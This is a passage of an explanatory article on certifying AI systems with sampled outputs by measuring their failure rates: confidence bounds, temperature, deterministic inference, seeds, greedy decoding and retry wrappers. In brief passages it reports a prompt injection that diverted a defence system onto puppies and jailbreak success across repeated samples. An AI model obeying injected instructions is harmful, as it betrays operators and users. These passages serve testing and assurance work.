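# Statistical acceptance of AI systems whose outputs are sampled

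## Sampled outputs, failure rates and what certification asks for

Statistical acceptance certifies a system by its failure rate. Testers run the system many times, count the failures, and accept it if the count shows, at a stated confidence, that the true failure rate is below a stated limit. Manufacturers have long accepted batches of components this way. The method matters for generative AI because a language model, or an agent built on one, can handle a request correctly on one run and fail on the next, with the same request and model. Conventional software testing largely assumes that this does not happen. Certifiers of such systems have to either remove the variation or measure it.

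### Where the variation comes from

A large language model does not directly produce a reply. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) compares this to a reader who reaches the bottom of a page mid-sentence and guesses how the sentence goes on. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, write this loop out formally. The probability of a whole output y for an input x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

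Pr(y | x) = Pr(y₁ | x) × Pr(y₂ | x, y₁) × Pr(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The *output distribution* for a fixed input is the set of all possible outputs, each with its probability. Each sampled token changes the probabilities for the tokens after it, so one unlikely token early on can change the rest of the answer.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. The model's raw output is a score for each token, and the software divides the scores by the temperature T before it turns them into probabilities, so that each token's probability is proportional to exp(score / T). *The Token Not Taken* (2026) illustrates this with four tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The formula gives these probabilities:

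| Temperature | Score 2.5 | Score 1.35 | Score 1.0 | Score −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that decoding at temperature zero is deterministic in theory, because all the probability goes to the top-scoring token. In practice, the hardware and serving software still cause some variation.

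Temperature changes how often a system fails, by an amount that depends on the model. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026), six of thirteen models lost between 17 and 38 accuracy points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The other seven lost at most 10. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model repeatedly on a single prompt and saw no harmful outputs at 0.7 and four at 1.0. A failure rate therefore applies to a model together with its settings, which buyers often cannot choose. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, the model accepts a temperature only when its reasoning is switched off. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list temperature among the parameters that can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic rejects any value but the default on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

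A model's answers can vary in wording but still agree in substance. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) ran each of 500 question–text pairs 50 times. After a second model matched up answers that differed only in phrasing, the output was the same more than 99% of the time. Results vary more when agents work on long tasks. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a set of tasks built from scientific software, 28% of model–task pairs had both a success and a failure within the first three valid attempts. Gemini had mixed outcomes on 33 of 85 tasks, and Astra on eight.

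### Failure probability for one input and for all of them

For certification, most of the detail in an output distribution can go. What matters is how much of the probability falls on outputs that count as failures. Somebody or something has to decide which outputs those are: a person, a program or another model, in each case the *grader*. The *per-input failure probability*, p(x), is the chance that one sampled output for input x is a failure:

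p(x) = the sum of Pr(y | x) over every output y that the grader counts as a failure

Nobody can compute this sum for a real model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and replies of 100 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible outputs, so testers have to estimate p(x) by sampling. But p(x) is still a definite number. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that once the agent, the task and the grader are fixed, the underlying probability stays the same even though the outcome varies randomly between attempts.

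A deployed system meets many inputs, some far more often than others. The distribution of inputs that it will meet in use is its *operational profile*. Write w(x) for the share of use that input x accounts for. The *average failure rate* is then the mean of p(x), weighted by how often each input occurs:

average failure rate = Σ w(x) · p(x), summed over all inputs x

In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, restated here in terms of failures, an agent fails 80% of the time on a task that makes up three quarters of the requests, and 20% of the time on the task that makes up the rest. Its average failure rate is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. If the two tasks swap shares, the rate drops to 0.35, although the agent is no better at either task. An average failure rate is therefore incomplete without an operational profile.

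### Deterministic, predictable, correct and safe

Arguments about certifying AI often slide between four properties that can come apart.

A system is deterministic if the same input and settings always give the same output. That output can still be wrong, as when a program returns 5 for 2 + 2 on every run.

Predictability is how much someone can know in advance about what a system will do. A cryptographic hash function is deterministic, yet nobody can predict its output without running it. Nobody can predict a single throw of a fair die either, but the proportion of sixes over many throws is predictable enough for a casino to plan around. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for whether an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.

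Correctness means that an output meets its specification. Safety concerns harm, and the two overlap less than one might expect. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adopts a definition of AI safety as avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", which doesn't mention a specification. A dosing program can correctly implement the table it was given and still be dangerous because the table contains a misprint. A wrong date format in a report is also an error, but it usually hurts nobody. Rabanser and colleagues similarly criticize accuracy scores for counting a formatting slip and the deletion of a user's files as one failure each.

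A failure rate can measure correctness or safety, depending on what the grader looks for. Neither measurement requires the system to be deterministic.

### What software assurance gets out of repeatability

Determinism is still useful for verification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual steps in a functional safety assessment: engineers identify hazards, judge the risks, turn them into safety requirements, build the system, verify it against each requirement, and document the evidence for the certifier. Repeatability reduces the testing needed for verification, because a test that passes once will pass again from the same starting state until someone changes the code. If a test passes before a change and fails after it, engineers can trace the failure to the change.

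Repeatability also helps engineers diagnose and fix faults. They can replay the failing input to observe the fault, then replay it after the repair to confirm that the fault is gone. *The Alignment Trap* (2025), a polemic against building advanced AI, argues that safety-critical systems must behave deterministically so that people can debug them and investigate accidents. Yet even its stated principle allows "a predictable distribution of outputs" as an alternative.

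Sampling undermines both uses. If p(x) is 0.1 for some input, a single run will pass nine times out of ten, so a pass is weak evidence. If an engineer sees a failure and makes a repair that has no effect, the replay will still pass nine times out of ten.

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires developers to trace every requirement down to code and every piece of code back up to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that such tracing presupposes deterministic behaviour, and quotes a European aviation study that found the link between requirements and implementation in machine learning to be "statistical rather than deterministic". Removing the randomness would make tests repeatable, but it would not make tracing possible, because a neural network's weights come from training and there is no low-level design to trace. The National Academies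 conclude that learned components have significant error rates, that formal proof methods do not scale to large networks, and that verification therefore has to rely on testing.

### Deterministic software also fails at a rate

There is an older reply to the demand for determinism, and it comes from aerospace. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, begin by conceding that software does not wear out. A program is either correct with respect to its specification or it isn't, and its faults are there from the first day. But the outside world feeds the program a stream of inputs that nobody controls. Some of these hit a fault and most do not, so the program in use produces errors "in a stochastic manner". If each input has the same chance p of triggering a failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure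 over n inputs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in 10,000, a program that handles 10,000 inputs has a 63% chance of failing at least once. For a deterministic program, p(x) is always 0 or 1, and the average failure rate is the share of the operational profile taken up by inputs where p(x) is 1. A sampled system differs only in that p(x) can also lie between 0 and 1.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects that software failures are systematic, meaning that they follow from design mistakes, and that treating them like random hardware breakdowns is infeasible and does nothing to uncover the mistakes. The last point seems right, because a failure rate doesn't show an engineer what to repair. Feasibility depends on how low a rate the application needs, and Butler and Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing could establish the rates required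 of life-critical software. But engineers can still count how often failures occur when the cause is systematic. In aviation, Rabanser and colleagues note, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires deterministic execution of flight-critical software and also sets a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

### Two systems that both fail 1% of the time

An average can hide the difference between these two kinds of failure. Take two systems with the same operational profile:

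- In System A, every input fails 1% of the time. p(x) is 0.01 for all x.
- In System B, 1% of inputs always fail and the rest never do. p(x) is 1 for a hundredth of the profile and 0 for everything else.

Systems A and B both have an average failure rate of 1%. System A fails at random, so it has no bad inputs to find. System B fails repeatedly on particular inputs, and could be an ordinary program with a bug or a language model that is consistently wrong about one subject. A user whose request fails on System A will probably succeed by trying again, but the same user on System B will keep failing. Rabanser and colleagues draw this contrast when they write that accuracy cannot be used to distinguish an agent that fails on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

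Real systems fall somewhere between System A and System B. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that a coding agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of its tasks on the first attempt and 52.9% within five attempts. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, as in System A, the agent would have solved about 88% of them within five independent attempts. The share solved would have stayed at 34.4% if each task were either always or never solvable, as in System B.

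### Trials, confidence and the upper bound

A tester doesn't know a system's true failure rate and has to infer it from test results.

The simplest kind of result comes from a *Bernoulli trial*, an experiment with two possible outcomes and a fixed chance of each, such as the toss of a coin that may be biased. To turn a test of an AI system into a series of Bernoulli trials, the tester draws an input at random from the operational profile, samples one output, has the grader mark it pass or fail, and repeats with a fresh draw. For both System A and System B, each trial fails with a probability equal to the average failure rate.

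If 100 such trials produce no failures, the observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. A system that fails 1% of the time has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of completing 100 independent trials without a failure, so a clean run is weak evidence against a rate of 1%. It is much stronger evidence against a rate of 5%, at which the probability of a clean run is only 0.6%. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 shows that a clean run has a 5% probability when the failure rate is 2.95%. The tester can then report an *upper confidence bound* of 2.95% at a *confidence level* of 95%.

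The same reasoning covers tests with failures. The bound is the failure rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a 5% chance. For one failure in 100 trials, the bound is 4.66%. Clopper and Pearson published the method in 1934, and Nazeri and colleagues apply it to language models. Nazeri and colleagues want both a lower and an upper limit, so they split the 5% between the two. For 100 trials with no failures, that would put the upper limit at about 3.6%. Acceptance needs only the upper limit, so the whole 5% can be applied to it.

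The 95% describes the method. If testers applied it to many systems, the bound would fall below the true failure rate in no more than 5% of the tests. This does not mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of being under 2.95%, because its failure rate is fixed and only the selection of trials was random. A tester who wants to be misled less often can choose a higher confidence level, but the bound will be looser. At 99%, the same 100 clean trials give a bound of 4.5%.

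*Lumos* (2025) gives an example of a certifiable claim: the probability that a system responds safely to prompts from a stated harm-eliciting distribution is at least 0.99. Data can support or fail to support this claim, but they cannot determine what the threshold should be. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) assigns that choice to the competent authority, which must publicly fix the acceptable failure probability before testing begins.

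## Deciding whether outputs must be exactly repeatable

Before writing a claim about a failure rate, a certifier has to decide whether a rate is enough or whether the system must also have *bit-exact determinism*, meaning that it gives exactly the same output whenever the input and settings are the same. *Distributional reproducibility* is a weaker property, which requires only that repeated tests give the same failure rates within sampling error, even if single outputs differ. Operators who run a language model on their own servers can now choose bit-exact determinism, though it has drawbacks.

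Researchers disagree about whether outputs should be exactly repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, treats varying outputs as a fault to find and fix. It rejects the idea that a little more noise does no harm in an already probabilistic system, calling this "defeatism". *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite side and calls bitwise determinism "neither necessary nor sufficient" for reproducibility. But it considers bitwise determinism essential for some uses, such as regression testing and forensic replay. Most of the disagreement disappears when each use is considered separately.

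### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

The variation that remains at temperature zero comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Its kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip) divide up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different token scores on two occasions, and if the two best tokens are nearly tied, their order can flip. Thinking Machines Lab points out that an identical batch gives identical results, and that a language model's normal computation doesn't depend on the order in which parallel processors finish, which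 many accounts blame for the variation. *Batch-invariant* kernels fix the problem by giving the same result for a request whatever else is in the batch.

To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. Both birthplaces are correct, so a grader checking the birthplace would have passed every reply in both experiments.

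In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern on ordinary chat requests. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a server handling several at once. The two versions of a reply typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but had almost nothing in common after the first difference.

### What it costs to remove the variation

Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 requests of about 100 output tokens each on one GPU, using the small model Qwen3-8B. The standard version of vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, took 26 seconds. A deterministic version took 55 seconds, or 42 after the lab improved one kernel. The improved version still took 62% longer than the standard one, though the lab had not tried hard to optimize it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that deterministic mode slowed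 SGLang, another serving program, by 34% on average, and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

These modes slow down every request in the batch, including those that don't need them. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests at once on SGLang and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer, throughput fell to 415. Their own system, LLM-42, checks only the requests that need determinism. It generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then recomputes them in fixed-size windows so that the sums always run in the same order. It sends matching tokens to the user, and after a mismatch it goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of requests need no such correction.

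Other engineers have kept the standard kernels and controlled the batch instead. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape, having found that batch-invariant operators can cut throughput by up to 74%. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch's size and layout for the runs an engineer wants to compare.

Deterministic serving has since become faster. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation arises when the server picks a different kernel for a different batch. Their system fixes that choice in advance. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the standard servers, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang. They also tested LLM-42 on a small model. Its median response time was 15–20% longer than Detent's when only 2% of requests were deterministic,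 and four to five times as long when all were. LLM-42 had slightly higher throughput on batches of long documents with few deterministic requests. The Detent team was testing a rival system, but its copy of LLM-42 ran within 1.1% of the official version's speed in the online tests.

In *Grounded Inference* (June 2026), O'Neill called exact reproducibility on large clusters practically infeasible without giving up the parallel processing that makes them fast. Detent's results on servers with four GPUs suggest that this is too pessimistic, at least for operators who control their own machines. Customers of a hosted model have less control over repeatability because the provider can change the model, software or hardware without telling them. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI promises only "mostly consistent" outputs even to customers who fix the seed.

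Operators also need to test whether a deterministic mode works on their model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared token scores bit by bit while varying how the server handled the same text. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang matched every time. On Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every kind of test. One vLLM configuration matched in 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed, and in none of 90 when the server cut the prompt into different pieces. A score mismatch doesn't always change the text, but it does mean the system isn't bit-exact.

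### Uses that call for exact repetition

Exact repeatability is most clearly useful for debugging the serving software. If outputs vary with the load on the server, an engineer who sees a small numerical difference cannot tell whether a bug or ordinary rounding caused it. Thinking Machines Lab describes the temptation to loosen the tolerance on a failing test until it passes.

Small differences can seriously disrupt reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers from the model and another recomputes their probabilities to update it. In an experiment by Xin and colleagues, a training run with mismatched programs collapsed, and its average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436. A run with programs that agreed bit for bit stayed stable and reached 0.843. Thinking Machines Lab also prevented a collapse without exact agreement, by using a statistical correction for the mismatch.

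Regression tests need exact repetition when a change is meant to leave the outputs the same, such as a rewrite of the serving software. Comparing outputs bit by bit is then the most sensitive test engineers can run. After a change to the model or the prompt, most outputs will differ anyway, so this comparison can't show whether the system got worse, and engineers have to compare failure rates instead.

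Incident investigators often ask for replay. A recording of the inputs and outputs already shows what the system did, but replay also lets them inspect the model's internal computation, which is too bulky to store for every request. Replay is less useful for finding the cause. If investigators suspect a misleading sentence in the input, they can remove it and run the request again, but in a deterministic system any edit may change the outcome, so a single changed result proves little. They would do better to sample many outputs with and without the sentence and compare the two failure probabilities.

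Exact replay also becomes harder with time. Xin and colleagues guarantee matching outputs only for the same model, software build, GPU type and settings, so an operator who wants to replay an incident years later has to preserve all of these. For an agent, the operator also needs a record of everything its tools returned.

An auditor may want to confirm which model produced an output, because a provider could advertise one model and run a cheaper one, or an attacker could swap in an altered copy. With bit-exact determinism, the auditor can rerun a recorded request on the declared model and compare the results. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) makes this kind of verification one of three conditions for governing AI agents, requiring that outsiders be able to confirm that an agent ran the computation stated in its credentials. If one agent in a chain can't be verified, nothing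 downstream of it can be verified either.

Zhou's condition does not strictly require repeatability. Replay is one way to meet it. The others are hardware attestation, in which a secure processor signs a statement of what software it is running, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let an outsider check a computation without seeing its private contents. Even the replay test tolerates some variation: the verifier flags only differences beyond a threshold that the agent has declared. Zhou compared nine models and found a 5.8-fold spread in how repeatable they were. For an agent that has passed n replay checks, Zhou bounds the remaining divergence from the declared model by

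ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With n = 100 and α = 0.05, this is 2.95%. The same formula gives the upper confidence bound for 100 trials without a failure, so an audit by replay also produces a statistical claim.

Tamper detection covers several problems. An operator can check that nobody has altered an approved model file by comparing its cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes) with that of the approved version, without running the model. It is harder to show that the file came from the code and data that the developer declared. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that the whole build should be repeatable bit for bit, so that an outsider can rebuild the model and expose a compromised build server. Hatta calls this difficult but not impossible for current deep learning. This requirement applies only to how the model is built, so a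 model that meets it could still sample its outputs in service.

### Rates can repeat when single outputs do not

None of these uses addresses whether a system is safe enough, which depends on how often it does harm. Joshi and colleagues therefore argue that determinism is unnecessary, because a sampled system with fixed settings can give stable failure rates over repeated tests. Determinism is also insufficient, because a system can repeat the same wrong answer every time. Similarly, a server can satisfy the formal definition by Qin and colleagues and still compute the wrong result.

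The best evidence for stable rates comes from a paper by Xin and colleagues that was written to promote determinism. They gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to a standard server at three levels of load. One model's solution text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33, while its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. A second model's text changed on 484 problems and its final answer on 16, while its accuracy varied by 0.3 points.

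Joshi and colleagues, however, cite work by Atil and others in which accuracy at temperature zero moved by double-digit percentages between runs of the same test. Success rates on school mathematics problems may be unusually steady because the problems have short, easily checked answers and the models solved nearly all of them. Distributional reproducibility should therefore be tested on the system in question.

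Researchers who use language models as instruments have reached a similar compromise. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) argues that exact reproducibility is not the ultimate goal of empirical research, and that researchers who insist on it give up the best models and their largest projects. It proposes "ε-reproducibility", which allows two runs of the same procedure to differ by a small amount ε.

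Some engineers already work this way. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 and found four ways of establishing trust in AI. In one, which they call statistical trust, results are correct if they stay within an accepted range. An architect of defence surveillance systems said, "The success is no longer digital, on or off." He also said that people will stop using a system if the same question gets completely different results, so he would let the wording vary as long as the facts stay the same.

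He also acknowledged that his customers struggle to define an acceptable success rate, and that the system can drift after approval, so somebody has to keep monitoring it. In one internal test, an injected instruction made the system talk about puppies instead of ships, and the only remedy he could offer was a full reset that erased everything it had learned. An automotive architect whose target was 10⁻⁸ failures per hour said his field lacked the tools to make any assurance case. The sample was chosen for variety and can't show how common these views are, but the complaints are specific: buyers need a threshold, and tests must be able to show whether a system meets it.

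### What a fixed seed does to System A

System A, from the previous section, fails 1% of the time on every input. Its operator can make it repeatable without turning off sampling. The random draws come from a number generator whose starting value, the *seed*, determines the whole sequence. LMSYS added per-request seeds to SGLang, so the same input and seed give the same sample even above temperature zero. Xin and colleagues replayed 512 sampled answers this way, under different batches, and all of them matched bit for bit.

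Suppose the operator permanently assigns a seed to each input, so that each input always produces the same output. Each seed had a 1% chance of producing a failure, so about 1% of inputs now fail every time and the rest never do. This turns System A into System B without making it any safer on average. If 10,000 inputs are equally common, the average failure rate will almost certainly be between 0.7% and 1.3%.

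Making outputs exactly repeatable changes who suffers from failures. A user whose input fails can no longer get a better output by trying again. As Joshi and colleagues also point out, an attacker who finds a failing input can reuse it as often as they like. Repeatability also helps the operator, because a known bad input keeps failing until somebody fixes the system, and a filter can block it in the meantime.

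The result also depends on the operational profile. If a single input makes up 20% of all use, there is a 1% chance that its seed makes it fail, and a fifth of all traffic fails with it. The expected failure rate is still 1%, but a fifth of it depends on one draw. Using the same seed for every input can be even riskier, because the draws for different inputs may no longer be independent.

Fixed seeds also make it easy to cheat on a test. A developer could keep changing the seed until all 100 inputs in a fixed test set pass. System A has a 37% chance of passing with any one seed, so the developer would need about three attempts on average. The test would then pass on every future run, but new inputs would still fail 1% of the time.

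### What greedy decoding does

A seed picks one output according to the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding instead takes the most likely token at each step and ignores the other probabilities, so it can raise or lower the average failure rate.

Suppose a model answers with a single token. On one input, the correct answer has a probability of 0.4 and three wrong answers have 0.2 each, so sampling fails 60% of the time and greedy decoding never fails. On another input, one wrong answer has a probability of 0.4 and three acceptable answers have 0.2 each, so sampling fails 40% of the time and greedy decoding always fails. The average failure rate after switching from sampling to greedy decoding depends on how common each kind of input is.

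The same applies to System A. If the most likely output is correct on every input, greedy decoding lowers the failure rate from 1% to zero. But if the 99% of acceptable probability is spread over thousands of phrasings and the other 1% falls on a single wrong output, the wrong output can be the most likely one. In principle this could happen on every input, which would raise the failure rate to 100%. The operator therefore has to test the system again after switching to greedy decoding, as after any other change of settings.

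Joshi and colleagues warn that greedy tests miss rare failures. In one of their examples, a prompt designed to elicit harmful text got a safe greedy reply, but three of 16 sampled replies were harmful. Across their tests, attacks on many models almost never succeeded on one attempt, but succeeded between 10% and 30% of the time when the attacker could take the worst of 16 or 32 samples.

Much of that rise comes from the number of attempts. System A fails 1% of single attempts, so its chance of failing at least once is 15% in 16 attempts and 28% in 32. The warning is sound for a developer who tests with greedy decoding and then deploys with sampling, because the tested system differs from the deployed one. Testing with greedy decoding is valid if the deployed system also uses it.

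### Tests passed by luck

Engineers of autonomous vehicles met this problem before language models were common. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, describe a test in which a car avoids a pedestrian. The car may have detected the pedestrian, or a randomized path planner may have picked a path that missed by chance. Since there is no single correct path, a program has to judge whether the car's behaviour was acceptable, and that program becomes safety-critical too. Citing earlier work by Koopman and Wagner, they ask developers to show that the vehicle passed each type of test because it operated safely and not by chance.

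Exact repetition does not meet this demand, because with a fixed seed the planner would take the same lucky path in every rerun and the car would always pass. Testers learn more by varying the scene and the seed, since luck will not hold up over many different trials. Even then, a high pass rate measures only how often the car avoids pedestrians, not how it does so, and the paper therefore also calls for evidence of why the car passed each time.

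A reader with a career in railway signalling commented on the post that this was like asking how to make Russian roulette safe without removing the bullet. The comparison is apt, but Russian roulette is dangerous because the player dies one time in six, and fixing the chamber in advance would not change that average. He also objected, correctly, that non-deterministic behaviour makes a system much harder to analyse and test, which is why the number of trials matters so much.

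### Determinism in official requirements

The US Federal Aviation Administration's requirement for deterministic execution is separate from its target for catastrophic errors. A language model with batch-invariant kernels and fixed seeds might meet the requirement for deterministic execution. That would not help it meet the error target, as the seeded version of System A shows, and it would not solve the tracing problem under DO-178C.

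Zhou cites Article 12 of the EU AI Act among the legal demands for traceability. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically over their lifetime, but it does not require them to produce the same output twice.

### Logs, seeds and checks around the model

An operator can meet most of the needs behind exact repeatability without requiring it. The simplest measure is to record each input, output, model version, setting and tool call result. To make the record trustworthy, Zhou links the entries in a hash chain, where each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so a later alteration breaks the chain. Digital signatures identify the agent that made each entry. In Zhou's tests with chains of 5 to 20 agents, the whole governance system added less than 0.02% overhead. The chain protects entries only after they are recorded, so it cannot reveal whether the information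 was false to begin with.

Logging the seed as well adds almost no overhead. Without batch-invariant kernels, a seed fixes the random draws but not the exact probabilities they are applied to, so a replay may match for a few hundred tokens and then diverge. Such a replay can still help an engineer find a mistake early in the output.

A third option is to let the model's outputs vary and put conventional software around it. O'Neill describes a wrapper that is the only component allowed to communicate with the model. It checks every output against fixed rules and sends failures back for another attempt, up to a limit such as three. If the output still fails, the wrapper halts and records the evidence for a person to review. O'Neill adds that exact repetition would not make the model's decisions explainable, since there would still be no logical steps to trace. Bosch and colleagues found similar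 designs in practice. The defence architect keeps factual data in a deterministic layer and uses the language model only to interpret it, and a government team never gives its model real personal data.

The benefit of such a wrapper depends on how many failures the check catches and on how they are distributed. Suppose that it catches 90% of failures, never rejects a good output and allows three attempts:

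| | Failures reaching users, one attempt | Failures reaching users, up to three attempts | Requests halted after three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.10% | 0.10% | fewer than 1 in a million |
| System B | 0.10% | 0.27% | 0.73% |

On System A, retries work well because a second attempt nearly always succeeds. On System B, a bad input fails on all three attempts, and if the check misses failures at random, each attempt is another chance for one to slip through. Retrying then lets through almost three times as many failures as blocking the request at the first failed check. If the check instead applies a hard rule and gives the same verdict on the same kind of failure, retries neither help nor harm System B.

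### Which uses need exact repeatability

An operator can now decide use by use:

| Use | Exact repeatability | What else would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in the serving software | Needed | Little else is as sensitive |
| Testing a change that should leave outputs alone | Needed | Little else is as sensitive |
| Inspecting the model's internal computation after an incident | Needed | Saving the internal computation at the time |
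| Rebuilding a model to check its origin | Needed, for training | Trusting the developer's records |
| Confirming which model produced an output | Helpful | Hardware attestation, zero-knowledge proofs, replay with a tolerance |
| Establishing what the system did in an incident | Not needed | A signed record of inputs, outputs and tool results |
| Showing that nobody has altered a log or a model file | Not needed | Cryptographic hashes |
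| Testing a new model or prompt | Not needed | Comparing failure rates |
| Showing that failures are rare enough | Not needed | Sampled trials |

Operators who need exact repeatability for some of these uses can turn it on for those and leave it off in service. Turning it on changes the kernels and may change the decoding rule, so the failure rate in a safety claim has to come from tests of the configuration used in service.

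## Writing a failure-rate claim that can be tested

Nobody can test the claim that an assistant "fails less than 1% of the time", because two careful testers could count different things and both be right. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example of a fully specified claim. A company wants a language model to answer customers' billing questions. It will accept a stated version of the service if the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of serious failures per billing-dispute conversation, for its own mix of customers, is below 2.5%. The numbers are invented, but each part of the claim affects what the testers have to do.

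### What counts as a failure

Zhao's claim covers only failures at or above a set level of severity, such as giving materially wrong billing advice, disclosing private account details, or telling a customer that a dispute is settled when it isn't. Awkward phrasing doesn't count. The definition of failure also has to cover borderline outcomes, such as a conversation that the customer abandons or that the model passes to a person.

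The choice of definition can change the result a great deal. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sampled 100 outputs for each of 90 safety-related prompts at temperature zero, then counted the failures in the same outputs under three definitions:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 5.4% | 1.3% |
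| Harmful output, or no refusal where the model should refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Depending on the definition, Gemma fails about 4, 11 or 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a "failure budget", a maximum weighted number of failures per 1,000 requests, set by the risk of the use. A credit-decision system and an internal search assistant would get different budgets even if they ran on the same model. Varying the limit with the risk makes sense, but the weights cause two problems. A system with few minor errors can make a grave one and stay within its budget. Clopper and Pearson's method also does not directly apply to a weighted count, because it requires a count of passes and failures. Setting a separate limit for each level of severity avoids both problems.

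### Failures per response, conversation, task or hour

Even at one failure per million responses, a service that gives a billion responses a day would have 1,000 failures a day. An operator can also start from the number of failures it can tolerate and calculate the rate. If it handles 100,000 conversations a month and can tolerate one serious failure a month, its limit is one serious failure per 100,000 conversations.

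A system's failure rate depends on the unit in which it is measured. If each response has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, a conversation with 20 responses has an 18% chance of at least one failure. For an agent, the natural unit is usually a whole task, and Zhao notes that the grader then has to check for harmful side effects along the way as well as checking the final answer. Systems that run continuously, such as aircraft controls, usually have failure limits per hour. Testers can convert a rate per request into a rate per hour only if they know how many requests arrive in an hour.

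### The inputs, the version and the settings

A test result applies to one operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmark scores don't show how reliable a model is when users' requests differ from the benchmark's questions. Zhao cites the paper's results for GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Its failure rate on a mix of the two sets could therefore be anywhere from about 9% to 45%. Broadwater's percentages also depend on a profile, in which 90 risky prompts are equally common, so they don't mean that Gemma fails on a fifth of ordinary requests.

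A profile should cover the wording of prompts as well as their topics. Zhao cites an experiment in which LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Operators can estimate the frequencies of common wordings from their logs and collect rare but important ones separately. When they are unsure of the frequencies, they can write the claim for a range of plausible profiles and require the system to pass under the least favorable one.

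The claim must also identify the system being tested. Zhao's list of what to specify includes the model's weights, system prompt, decoding settings, document retrieval, filters, caching and routing, with a separate version number for the grader. In Broadwater's tests, GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to about 3% at 0.8, so testers can't assume that a low temperature is safer.

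### The limit and the confidence

A failure-rate claim sets a limit for the service and a confidence level for the test. In Zhao's example, the testers estimate a serious-failure rate of 1.8%, with an upper bound of 2.9%. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would give these figures. The company does not accept the service because the upper bound is above the 2.5% limit, even though the estimate is below it. The evidence is too weak to show that the service is under the limit, but it doesn't show that the service is over it either.

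### Three forms of the claim

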